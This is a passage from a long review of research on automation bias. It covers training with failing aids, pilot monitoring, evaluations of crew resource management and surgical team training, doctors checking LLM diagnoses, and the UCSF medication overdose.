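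The other measures may still have helped, despite the null results. In the student experiment, the must-verify group followed 0.53 fewer wrong directives than the could-verify group. Given the spread of the scores, the data are compatible with anything from a slight increase in errors to a reduction of about 1.4, so an order to verify could be worthless or as effective as the automation bias briefing.

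All the groups had also heard that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges could not, so the experiment compared stronger warnings with a weaker one. No group started out believing the aid was perfect, and people who do believe that might gain more from an instruction to check.

The most important limitation is that the experiments used briefings, in which people are told to verify the automation. A good cockpit procedure also specifies who verifies it, when, against which instrument, and what each pilot says aloud. After a fire warning, for example, one pilot could read out the alert and the other the engine's temperature before either touches a thrust lever. Crews could rehearse this until it became routine.

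The experiments with students and professional crews did not test a procedure of that kind, so their results don't show whether it works. Berman watched airline crews leave out calls they had practised for years, and a crew could learn to recite a temperature without reading it. But a rehearsed check at least gives pilots something definite to do when the warning sounds, which the briefings seem not to have done. Another approach is to let people experience automation failures during training, instead of just hearing about them.

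An experiment could settle the matter by giving some crews a briefing and others a rehearsed check, and having a third group of pilots fly alone in the same simulator. It would have to record where the pilots looked, because phantom memory makes their accounts unreliable. If crews varied as much as Skitka's students, each group would need about 220 crews for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a reduction of half an error in six. Having each crew fly both with and without the procedure would reduce that number, but a pilot who has already met one false fire warning will be more suspicious of the next.

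## Training people with automation that fails

Even the best briefing about automation bias left students following more than two in five wrong directives. Instructors can go further by letting the aid fail while trainees are using it. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this in several experiments. Trainees who had seen the aid fail checked it more than those who had only heard a warning, but mainly for the kind of failure they had already seen.

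### Learning the job by hand

The trainees were engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system kept oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within limits until a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor. An automated aid then raised an alarm and displayed the cause, and the student had to send the right repair order. Students also had to record a reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

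Before they used the aid, the students spent up to four hours learning to find and manage the faults without it. Someone who cannot diagnose a leaking valve unaided cannot tell whether the aid's diagnosis is correct.

As in the laboratory's experiments on pairs, students checked a diagnosis by clicking to open the system's own readings, and the computer recorded which ones each student opened. The researchers compared this record with their list of the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis. A student who opened three of the four readings needed would score 75 per cent.

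The list makes it possible to tell whether a student is skipping only non-essential readings or essential ones too. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that over two hours students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening about 93.5 per cent of the essential ones. Counting clicks alone would have made this look like growing complacency.

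In the same experiment, 42 students used some version of the aid and 14 worked by hand. When the aid was right, students who had it diagnosed nearly all the faults correctly, compared with about 91 per cent for those without it. But when it gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 followed it, although they had all heard that it was imperfect and that they should check it. Thirteen of the 14 students working by hand diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not unusually hard.

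One version of the aid only named the fault, another also listed what to do, and the most automated one carried out the repair once the student agreed. The share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between the three versions. With 14 students per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but there was no sign that leaving more of the work to the student prevented the error.

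### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

A diagnostic aid can fail to report a fault, which can lead to an omission error, or it can name the wrong cause, which can lead to a commission error. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether practice with missed alarms protects people against both kinds of error.

The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail. For one group, it then worked correctly on all ten practice faults. For the other, it missed two, and the experimenter told the students which faults they had detected, to make sure they knew about the misses. The test that followed had 14 faults over 100 minutes. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

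| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Students who missed the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

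Students who had practised with missed alarms looked around more when nothing seemed wrong. Most of them caught the first fault that the aid missed, while most students who had only been warned about missed alarms did not. The warned students did much better the next time, so they seem to have learned about as much from one real miss as the others had from training, where missing a fault doesn't put anyone at risk.

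These percentages are based on few students. They fit two out of eleven in the trained group, and eight out of ten and then two out of nine in the other group, which should have had twelve. Bahner and colleagues do not explain the difference. Even if both students missing from the count of ten had caught the fault, two-thirds of the group would still have missed it.

Practice with missed alarms did not improve how students checked diagnoses. The two groups checked the first nine equally thoroughly, and about equal shares followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. That wrong diagnosis was a weak test of the training, because both groups had already experienced two missed alarms during the test. Even so, 17 of the 23 students accepted it from an aid that had just missed two faults.

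Bahner and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by the same laboratory produced the reverse pattern. The aid in that experiment gave wrong diagnoses during practice but never missed a fault. The trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they did not look for faults more when there was no alarm.

The students seem to have judged the alarm and the diagnosis separately, as if they came from two different devices. This is sensible up to a point, since a pilot whose fuel gauge fails has little reason to doubt the compass. But it means a course has to include a failure of each function that trainees will rely on, as Bahner and colleagues recommend. If pilots behave like these students, a crew that has practised with a false fire warning may be no better at noticing that a levelling mode never armed.

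Students who missed an unannounced fault were no more likely than others to follow the wrong diagnosis. The experiment therefore found no sign that some people are simply too trusting and make both kinds of error, though with 23 students only a strong link would have shown up.

### The effect of one early failure

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) studied how good and bad experiences with an aid combine, using a larger group of 88 students. All had learned the task by hand, practised with an aid that was always right, and been told that they should still check it. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the experiment was wrong. The aid then gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses before the wrong one the researchers were studying.

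| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

A single early failure was followed by a drop of more than three-quarters in commission errors, but the evidence is limited because it rests on only eleven errors. The paper's statistical test gives a probability below 3 per cent that so large a difference would arise by chance. An exact test, which suits small counts better, gives just under 5 per cent. The earlier finding that wrong diagnoses in practice increase checking makes the result more believable.

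In this task, students who accepted a wrong diagnosis and ordered the wrong repair could soon tell, because the alarm light stayed red and they had to keep controlling the system by hand. Many real errors give no such feedback. A pilot who accepts a slightly wrong descent calculation may land normally and never find out, so an instructor who wants trainees to learn from a failure has to make sure they know it happened.

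Reichenbach and her co-authors expected each correct diagnosis to make students trust the aid more and check it less. Students would then skip still more checks, because skipping one usually does no harm. A failure would have the opposite effect. As expected, students' ratings of their trust in the aid rose while it was right and fell sharply after a failure. It took about twenty correct diagnoses to restore the trust lost after one early failure.

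The students' checking did not follow their trust. Those who had seen an early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others, and the gap persisted over two hours while trust recovered. Errors did not become more common after a longer run of correct diagnoses. Among students with no earlier failure, errors were somewhat rarer after twenty correct diagnoses than after five, though that difference could easily be chance. So an instructor who asks trainees how much they trust the system would learn little about whether they are still checking it.

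### Opening the right reading and missing what it shows

Reichenbach and colleagues found that six of the eleven students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had not opened every reading needed to see that the aid was wrong. The other five had opened them all and followed the aid anyway.

The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the diagnosis, and the researchers then asked what the readings had shown. Four of the five could not answer correctly. Three of them reported a normal nitrogen flow, which they would have seen if the aid had been right, but the flow had been much lower. The fifth student knew about the contradictory readings but could not give a clear reason for going along with the aid. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, all but four recalled everything they had checked.

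This resembles the airline pilots' false memory of an engine fire, and here too the memory may have formed only after the decision. But inattention is the simpler explanation, and the other experiment by Manzey and colleagues provides some evidence for it, because 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings.

In that experiment, students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who missed it kept to their usual pace, checking as they had been trained to do but apparently without taking in the numbers. The extra time may have been a result of noticing the error rather than the cause, since people will probably look again at a surprising number. Telling students to spend longer on every reading might therefore not help.

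An instructor who only recorded which displays a trainee opened would have given full marks to five of Reichenbach's eleven. It would be better to ask the trainee to state the value before accepting the diagnosis, and better still to ask what the value should be if the diagnosis is right. A trainee who has said "the flow should be normal" can then compare the reading with that expectation.

### Teaching pilots what to expect

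NASA researchers reached a similar view of monitoring. The FAA wanted to know how airlines could train pilots to monitor the flight path better, so Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, looked for methods in aviation, medicine, air traffic control, driving and elite sport.

They concluded that monitoring means making sense of the situation, and that teaching pilots to move their eyes in a fixed pattern leaves most of this untaught. A skilled pilot uses a mental picture of what the aircraft is doing to predict the next reading. When the reading differs, the pilot is surprised and tries to find out why. A pilot who has no prediction can look at the same display and learn nothing from it.

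The case for teaching pilots a scan is also weakened by the lack of a good scan to teach. Eye-tracking studies show roughly how pilots divide their time among the displays during common manoeuvres, but Mumaw and colleagues judge that these studies have not described expert monitoring. They would also like the two pilots to complement each other instead of looking at much the same things, a habit Jarvis called parallel monitoring.

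In their review, Mumaw and colleagues also think that "exhortations to remain vigilant will not be effective", because close attention can flag within fifteen minutes. Like the FAA, they would rather teach pilots to plan their workload.

They consider a four-part training cycle promising. The instructor explains a concept, briefs the pilots on the exercise, runs it in a simulator, and discusses it with them afterwards. An aid that fails fits naturally into the simulator exercise. In a lesson on autopilot modes, for example, the instructor might explain when the levelling mode arms, ask the pilots what they expect to see as they descend to 10,000 feet, and then prevent the mode from arming. In the discussion, the pilots would say when they first suspected a problem and what made them look.

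Mumaw and colleagues also suggest a structure for what the two pilots tell each other. During the same descent, the pilots might use it like this.

| What the pilots discuss | What one of them might say |
|---|---|
| The current objective | "We're levelling at 10,000." |
| Possible threats | "There's a tailwind, so we may be fast." |
| What to watch | "Check the armed mode as well as the altitude." |
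| What should happen | "The levelling mode should be armed now and take over near the end." |
| When to speak up | "If it isn't armed by 12,000, tell me." |

The last two lines give the pilot monitoring an agreed reason to speak if the mode callout is missing at 12,000 feet, without having to decide whether the omission is worth mentioning.

This approach has a clearer rationale than a general order to monitor, but a plausible account of a skill does not show that a course will teach it. In *Training Monitoring Skills in Helicopter Pilots*, Potter, Blickensderfer and Boquet (2014) examined online lessons for helicopter crews and described earlier experiments on training programmes for monitoring as "nearly nonexistent". The NASA group followed its review with its own experiment, *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (2021). The flight director is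 a display cue that shows the pilot how to steer. Billman (2025) has since described a tutorial that teaches pilots to monitor by asking questions and testing their expectations, and that specifies what the two pilots should communicate.

### Choosing the failures

Anyone designing a course in which an automated aid fails first has to list what the aid does. Airliner automation raises alerts, calculates a path and changes modes, and the Berlin results suggest that practice with a failure in one of these functions may not carry over to the others. Likewise, training for a hospital system that flags sick patients and suggests diagnoses would need to include at least one sick patient the system misses and at least one wrong diagnosis.

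The course should also include errors that trainees can't detect from one glance at a gauge, so that they practise the checks they are most likely to skip. In the 2012 experiment, students completed 97.6 per cent of the necessary checks when these required only two readings, but 91.1 per cent when they also had to operate a control and see how the system responded. Students with the most automated aid, which would carry out the whole repair for them, were the most likely to skip part of these longer checks. They usually opened the readings but left out the control actions.

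It is less clear how often the aid should fail. Bahner and colleagues had it miss two faults in ten, and in Reichenbach's experiment one wrong diagnosis was enough to make a difference. Neither experiment compared failure rates. One or two failures of each kind, mixed with many correct outputs, seems a reasonable starting point, because trainees also need practice accepting good advice.

A course with too many failures could teach people to distrust an aid that is nearly always right. Suppose a real aid gives one wrong diagnosis in a thousand, and the training leads people to reject 2 per cent of its correct ones. They would make about twenty needless rejections for each wrong diagnosis the aid gave. That could still be worthwhile if a rejection takes a minute and an error kills someone, but not if each rejection delays urgent treatment.

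Reichenbach's results are fairly reassuring about needless distrust. Students who had seen an early failure did not take significantly longer to decide than the others, and their trust largely recovered. However, the paper does not report how often they rejected correct diagnoses, which is the most direct measure of such distrust. A course should count how often trainees reject correct diagnoses as well as how often they accept wrong ones. The instructor should also tell trainees that the aid fails far more often in the exercise than it will at work, and give them the real failure rate if it is known.

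The experiments give almost no guidance on when to repeat the training. The effect of an early failure lasted for the two hours that Reichenbach measured. Manzey and colleagues point out that these effects develop over months and years in real work, but a laboratory has to compress them into a few hours. An airline could find out when its pilots' checking starts to decline by hiding a subtle failure in otherwise ordinary simulator sessions at different intervals after the course.

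All the students in these Berlin experiments trained and worked alone. Other experiments by the same laboratory found that people check less when a partner shares the job, but the failure-exposure studies did not test whether trained people keep checking when they have a partner. A pilot who has learned to doubt a diagnosis also has to persuade a colleague who may not have had the same training. If both pilots train on the same failure, they may learn to look in the same place. Training them on different failures might make their checks more independent, but this is also untested.

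### Training doctors to question AI

Researchers have recently begun to study how training affects doctors who use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to diagnose patients. Much as in the spacecraft simulation, the system names a likely cause and is often right, and the doctor has other evidence to check it against. But doctors seldom have an agreed list of checks that would settle a diagnosis, so it is harder to judge how thoroughly they have verified the advice.

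In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for a randomised trial of how much physicians over-rely on ChatGPT-4o when making diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* aims to find out whether physicians are less accurate when they receive wrong recommendations than when they receive error-free ones. The physicians had already been trained in AI and could choose whether to use the model's advice.

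Both groups in the trial were physicians trained in AI, and the control group received error-free advice. The trial can therefore show whether trained physicians are still vulnerable to bad advice, but not how much the training helped them, because untrained physicians might have done just as well or considerably worse. A fall in accuracy would be a reason not to treat an AI course as sufficient protection, but it would not be evidence that the course was useless.

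*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports a pilot exercise run by teachers at an American medical centre. Second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked with a chatbot built into a web application. Because the lecture was part of the exercise, the pilot seems to have had no comparison group that skipped the lecture, so any student who caught the chatbot's mistakes might have done so without it.

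The comparison groups in the Berlin experiments had also been trained. Their members had learned the task by hand and heard a warning about the aid, and differed only in not having seen it fail. For an employer who already warns its staff, this is more useful than a comparison with untrained people, because it shows what seeing the failures adds.

Some clinicians want to bring the same method into hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review of AI in treating sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), recommends simulations that deliberately include wrong advice from the AI. It also suggests that clinicians make their own assessment before they see the AI's. The review does not test either proposal.

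In a fairly simple trial, researchers could randomly assign doctors to an AI lecture, the same lecture plus practice with a model that is sometimes wrong, or no training. Some weeks later, all the doctors would work through the same cases with a mix of right and wrong advice. The researchers would count how often each group accepted wrong diagnoses and rejected right ones. They would also ask the doctors what the test results had shown, since a doctor can open a blood test result and still miss the abnormal value.

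## Testing whether team training changes behaviour and outcomes

The Berlin researchers measured errors in a laboratory soon after the training. An airline or hospital that pays for a course wants to know whether its staff still work differently months later, and whether fewer people get hurt. Reviewers of CRM training usually sort the evidence into four levels, a scheme from D. L. Kirkpatrick's work on evaluating training. The examples below are for an imaginary course on autopilot modes.

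| Level | What it covers | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Whether trainees valued the course | Pilots call it useful in a questionnaire |
| Learning | What they know and believe afterwards | Pilots can say when the levelling mode should arm |
| Behaviour | What they do at work | Pilots check the armed modes on ordinary flights |
| Results | What the organisation gains | Fewer aircraft descend past their cleared altitude |

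The evidence gets harder to collect towards the bottom of the table. A questionnaire takes five minutes, but an airline may need years of flights to show that altitude errors have become rarer. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. A pilot can enjoy the course and pass the test, but still not read the armed modes on the last flight of a long day.

### Watching crews at work

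The most direct way to measure behaviour is to put an observer on ordinary flights, as Berman did. The observer sees crews in their usual conditions but cannot control what happens. The automation will almost certainly work, so the observer can count skipped checks but will rarely find out whether the crew would have caught a failure.

In a simulator, an instructor can give every crew the same failure. Airlines run full simulated flights, called line-oriented flight training, in which crews practise working together without putting their licences at risk. The drawback is that crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

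A rater then scores the crew, perhaps from 1 to 5 on communication and separately on sharing the workload. Two raters can watch the same flight and disagree, so raters need training too. The National Research Council listed special training for instructors and evaluators among the features of high-impact CRM programmes.

A crew can score well on teamwork and still miss an automation failure. Suppose the levelling mode fails to arm during a descent. The first officer gives a clear briefing, the captain invites comments, and they divide the work sensibly, but neither of them checks the armed modes. A rater scoring teamwork could fairly give this crew top marks even though the aircraft descends through its cleared altitude. To assess how well crews monitor automation, the rater must separately record whether and when each crew noticed that the mode had not armed.

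Hospitals can test behaviour with surprise simulations in the workplace, which airlines can't do on flights with passengers. The Dutch trial *Effect of obstetric team training on team performance and medical technical skills* randomly assigned the obstetric departments of 24 hospitals to a day of team training or to none. More than six months later, researchers ran two unannounced simulated scenarios in the delivery rooms. The staff could not prepare, and any short-lived enthusiasm from the training had time to wear off.

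### Reviews of CRM training

In 1997 the National Research Council said that a decade of data showed that CRM training could change crews' attitudes and behaviour, and that these changes increased the margin of safety.

It also described United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10 that lost all its hydraulic systems and flight controls in 1989 when an engine broke apart. The crew worked well with air traffic controllers to choose an airport and get rescue teams ready before the attempted landing at Sioux City. They credited the CRM training that United had introduced after the Portland crash, though they could not know how they would have done without it.

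Four years later, Salas, Burke and colleagues (2001) were more cautious in *Team training in the skies*, a review of 58 published accounts of CRM training in aviation. Trainees generally liked the training, learned from it and changed their behaviour in the ways the courses intended. But Salas and his co-authors could not tell whether the training had made flying safer.

They complained that many evaluations did not collect data at several levels. If one airline measures attitudes and another measures behaviour, nobody can tell whether the pilots whose attitudes improved also changed how they fly.

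A follow-up review, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), covered 28 more accounts, from medicine, shipping, nuclear power and offshore oil as well as aviation. Trainees still liked the courses, but the effects on learning and behaviour were now mixed, and the effect on safety was still unknown. The newer courses may have been worse, or the newer evaluations may have been stricter. Both reviews relied on published accounts, and organisations have little reason to publish an account of a course that made no difference.

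O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*, found that US naval aviators thought the training was useful, generally knew its content and had positive attitudes towards it. However, mishap data from 1997 to 2007 provided no good evidence that the training was affecting the mishap rate.

O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014) pooled studies of CRM courses in acute medical care in *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, covering clinical outcomes as well as the three lower levels of evaluation. They still wanted stronger research designs, with several hospitals and specialties, measurements at several levels and longer follow-up.

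The average effect of many courses may be a poor guide to the effect of any one of them, because "CRM training" covers very different things. According to the National Research Council, the programmes that worked had support from both management and unions, and gave people practice and feedback instead of lectures. The FAA's workshop for air traffic controllers had few of these features. It was a single three-day event with no simulation, each facility had to find the money for it, and nobody planned to measure its effects.

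None of these reviews reached a conclusion about errors caused by automation. O'Connor and his colleagues came closest when they said that CRM training would have to evolve as highly automated aircraft entered naval service.

### Why accident rates cannot settle the question

Airlines have too few accidents to test a course by comparing accident rates before and after it. Suppose an airline operates 500,000 flights a year and has one serious accident per million flights, or one every two years, and a new course halves that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need nearly 50 accidents before the course and about half as many after it, which would take almost a century in each period.

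Pooling data from many airlines would shorten the wait, but aircraft, weather forecasts and air traffic control also improve over the same years. Researchers couldn't credit a falling accident rate to CRM without a comparison group of similar airlines that did not teach it, which would be hard to find because regulators now require the training. Counting only accidents in which a crew trusted faulty automation would leave even fewer to study.

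Deaths and complications are much more common in hospitals than accidents are in airlines, and many hospitals adopted team training at different times. Researchers could therefore attempt comparisons in hospitals that would not be feasible in aviation.

### Surgery in the Veterans Health Administration

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) runs hospitals for former members of the US military. In 2006 it began introducing a CRM-based training programme in its surgical departments. After two months of preparation, each hospital closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge one another over safety risks, and to use a checklist to guide a briefing before each operation and a debriefing after it. The trainers then coached each hospital by telephone for a year.

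*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 trained hospitals with 34 that had not yet had the training, using data on 182,409 operations. Deaths within 30 days fell by 18 per cent in the trained hospitals and by 7 per cent in the others.

The VHA scheduled hospitals for training partly by how ready they were, not at random, and ready hospitals may have been more likely to improve anyway. The trained hospitals also started with a higher death rate than the untrained ones, 17 per 1,000 operations against 15, and both groups ended at 14. A group that has had an unusually bad year tends to do better the next year with or without training.

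Neily and colleagues compared trained and untrained hospitals that had similar death rates, sizes and other characteristics at the start. Death rates fell about 50 per cent more in the trained hospitals, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The result depends heavily on the matching. Without it, the declines were 18 and 7 per cent, and the confidence intervals suggest that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

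Two other findings support the programme. Each additional quarter of training and coaching was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations, and death rates were lower where hospitals reported holding more briefings. But hospitals accumulated training as time passed, so a general decline in deaths would explain some of the link between longer training and fewer deaths. Nobody audited the hospitals' reports of their briefings.

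Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011) found in *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* that complications also decreased. They used data from the same study, so their finding adds detail to the first result but does not independently confirm it.

### Labour wards

A randomised trial avoids the VHA's selection problem. Nielsen, Goldman and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Teamwork Training on Adverse Outcomes and Process of Care*, randomly assigned seven American hospitals to CRM-based training for their labour wards and eight to carry on as usual. Instructors from the seven hospitals took a three-day course and then taught their colleagues, 1,307 staff in all. The trial covered 28,536 deliveries.

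The main measure was the share of deliveries with at least one bad outcome for the mother or baby, ranging from a severe tear to a death. Before the training, this share was 9.0 per cent in the hospitals due to receive it and 9.4 per cent in the others. Afterwards, it was 8.3 per cent in the trained hospitals and 7.2 per cent in the untrained ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

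The researchers also timed eleven steps in care, such as the wait for an epidural. Only the time from deciding on an emergency caesarean to starting it differed significantly, at 21 minutes in trained hospitals and 33 minutes elsewhere. If the training had no effect and the eleven measures were independent, there would be a 43 per cent chance that at least one would look significant (1 − 0.95<sup>11</sup>). Twelve minutes could matter a great deal to a baby in distress, though. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the gain may have come from the emergency teams that hospitals set up as part of the programme.

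The trial was much smaller than its number of deliveries suggests. Women in the same hospital share its staff and habits, so a thousand deliveries there tell researchers less than a thousand spread over many hospitals. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample by the following number, where n is the average number of patients per hospital and r measures how alike patients in the same hospital are:

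1 + (n − 1) × r

After the training, the hospitals averaged about 1,391 deliveries each, and r was 0.015. The divisor is therefore about 22, so the 20,863 deliveries in that period carried roughly as much information as 950 independent ones. Nielsen and colleagues say their results are compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. They estimate that a trial would need 11 to 13 hospitals in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a 40 per cent reduction in bad outcomes.

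The course may also have been too short, since the main session lasted four hours and the hospitals had only four months to train everyone and start using the new methods. At the hospital that coordinated the trial, bad outcomes took 9 to 12 months to fall significantly. Several of the researchers had a financial interest in team training, so they had no obvious reason to prefer a negative result. The trial detected no benefit from this course in the time available, but that falls well short of showing that team training doesn't work.

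### Two results for the surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team checks the patient's identity and allergies, and everyone gives their name and role. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals around the world. The results were so good that thousands of hospitals adopted it.

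Ontario then made its hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations from a three-month period before each hospital adopted a checklist with operations from a three-month period after.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
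| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

The Ontario reductions were not statistically significant, but the checklist may still have saved lives. The data are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. If the checklist caused the small drop in the death rate, it saved about 60 lives in three months for very little money. But the data make it hard to believe that the checklist nearly halved deaths in Ontario, as it seemed to do in the eight hospitals.

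The two results are closer when we compare similar hospitals. In the four sites that Haynes and colleagues studied in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which was also not significant. Deaths fell further in the four sites in poorer countries, from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent. Two of the eight hospitals had not routinely used a pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood, and three had not routinely given antibiotics in the operating room to prevent infection. A checklist that prompts a team to do these things can help more in a hospital that does not already do them.

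### Why the studies disagree

Neither checklist study had a control group, and the labour ward trial shows how much that can matter. Bad outcomes fell from 9.0 to 8.3 per cent in the trained hospitals, but they fell by more in the untrained ones. Without that comparison, Nielsen and colleagues might have called the course a modest success. A similar background trend could have inflated the improvement that Haynes and colleagues found. In Ontario, an unrelated worsening in surgical patients' outcomes could have hidden a benefit from the checklist.

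The hospitals also differed in how seriously they took the new procedures. Haynes and colleagues required a local leader and management support at every site, and checked some of what the teams did. Practice did change, with the share of patients who received all six safety measures the study tracked rising from 34 to 57 per cent, but 43 per cent still missed at least one.

Ontario's hospitals reported their own compliance with the checklist, and almost all the large community hospitals later put it at 99 or 100 per cent. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted these figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. A nurse who reads the checklist aloud can truthfully record it as done even if the surgeon wasn't listening.

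Both the Ontario and VHA programmes were compulsory, so the VHA's year of coaching seems a more likely explanation than compulsion for Ontario's weaker result. Urbach and colleagues point out that the other studies with benefits as large as the original ones had combined the checklist with team training or a broader safety system. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals also ran some kind of education or special programme, so this explains the weak result only if theirs were less thorough.

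Deaths after surgery are more common than air crashes but still rare enough to make changes in their number hard to detect. Haynes and colleagues reported a fall that amounts to roughly 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after it. The typical Ontario hospital had about five deaths in each three-month period, so even a fall to zero would not have been statistically significant. It is therefore unsurprising that none of the 101 hospitals had a significant change by itself.

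The programmes also combined several measures. VHA hospitals received joint training, briefings, checklists and coaching. If deaths fell because of the programme, any of these could have been responsible, and an airline or hospital that copied only the day of classroom training might see no benefit. Neily and colleagues think the briefings were key because they gave the team a last chance to correct problems. Staff described learning in briefings that a patient was taking blood thinners, or that they needed other equipment. These accounts make the explanation plausible, but the study did not test the briefings separately.

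### Better teamwork and automation errors

None of these four hospital studies measured errors caused by automation. Some of the deaths and complications may have resulted from a wrong reading or a missed alarm, but the researchers did not count those cases separately.

The problems that VHA teams caught in briefings were mostly ones that someone could find by asking a colleague or reading the patient's notes. The crew of United 173 had the same kind of problem with their fuel. Training that gets people to share what they know could save many lives but still do little about automation errors that nobody has noticed.

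The surgical checklist includes a check of one monitoring device, the pulse oximeter. Before anaesthesia, the team confirms that it is on the patient and working. This check should catch an oximeter that someone forgot to attach or switch on, but it does not prepare the team for one that later shows a normal value while the patient turns blue.

An overall improvement can hide an increase in automation errors. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 harmful events a year, 20 of which happen because staff followed a computer's wrong advice. Team training cuts the other 980 by a tenth, to 882, but also makes colleagues quicker to agree, so the 20 rise to 30. The total still falls from 1,000 to 912. There is no evidence that team training has this side effect, but a study that counts only the total could not detect it.

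A hospital could check by adding a false monitor reading to unannounced simulations like the Dutch ones. Raters would score the teamwork as usual and also record whether anyone compared the reading with the patient. If trained teams got better scores but followed the false reading just as often, the hospital would need a different course for that problem.

The closest evidence from aviation is Mosier's experiment with professional crews, who were still prone to automation bias some twenty years after airlines began teaching CRM. Mosier did not compare crews with and without CRM training, so the experiment can't show how much worse the bias might have been without the training.

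## Adapting the procedures to clinical and AI-assisted teams

Hospitals have borrowed checklists, briefings and challenge scripts from airlines. Procedures for checking automation are harder to transfer because they depend on cockpit features that a hospital ward or an office may lack. Five of these features matter most.

| What the procedures depend on | Cockpit example | What happens without it |
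|---|---|---|
| A source of information independent of the automation | The controller's clearance | People compare the automation's output with itself |
| A visible display of what the automation is doing | The flight mode annunciator | A colleague has nothing to read out or confirm |
| Agreed limits for deviation | The final gate at 500 feet | Each person has to judge whether a problem is worth mentioning |
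| A second person with time to watch | The pilot monitoring | The check comes late or not at all |
| Authority to stop | The go-around | People notice the error and carry on |

The crew of Qantas Flight 32 had most of these in 2010, when an engine on their Airbus A380 burst soon after take-off from Singapore and damaged many other systems. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes how the alerting system kept listing actions for the crew, often repeating them, while a fuel leak made the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. The software could not take the wider situation into account. The crew eventually set its list aside, worked out which systems still functioned, and landed safely.

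They had well over an hour to do this, other instruments to consult, and the authority to disregard the automation, but a nurse with a suspicious prescription may have none of these.

### The overdose at UCSF

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy at a children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) swallowed 38½ tablets of the antibiotic Septra instead of one. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, talked to the people involved and built his book *The Digital Doctor* around the case.

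In *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, Salber traces the error to a unit of measurement. A pharmacist asked the doctor who had ordered the drug to change the dose in her order to 160 milligrams. The ordering screen accepted either total milligrams or milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and it kept the unit from the last entry, which was milligrams per kilogram. The doctor typed 160, meaning the total, and the computer multiplied it by the boy's weight. The resulting order was for 38½ tablets of 160 milligrams each, or 6,160 milligrams, which implies that he weighed about 38.5 kilograms.

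The Incidental Economist's *Our safer, yet imperfect, automated systems* calls the doctor's mistake a mode error and compares it to typing with Caps Lock on. The doctor pressed keys that would have been right if the computer had been in a different mode. The crew of Asiana 214 made a similar mistake with the autothrottle.

The order, now signed by a doctor, went back to the pharmacy, and a robot packed the tablets. The nurse who received them had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a ward she didn't know. According to Ophthalmology Business (2017), she had only given this drug as a liquid or into a vein, so she didn't know how many tablets were normal.

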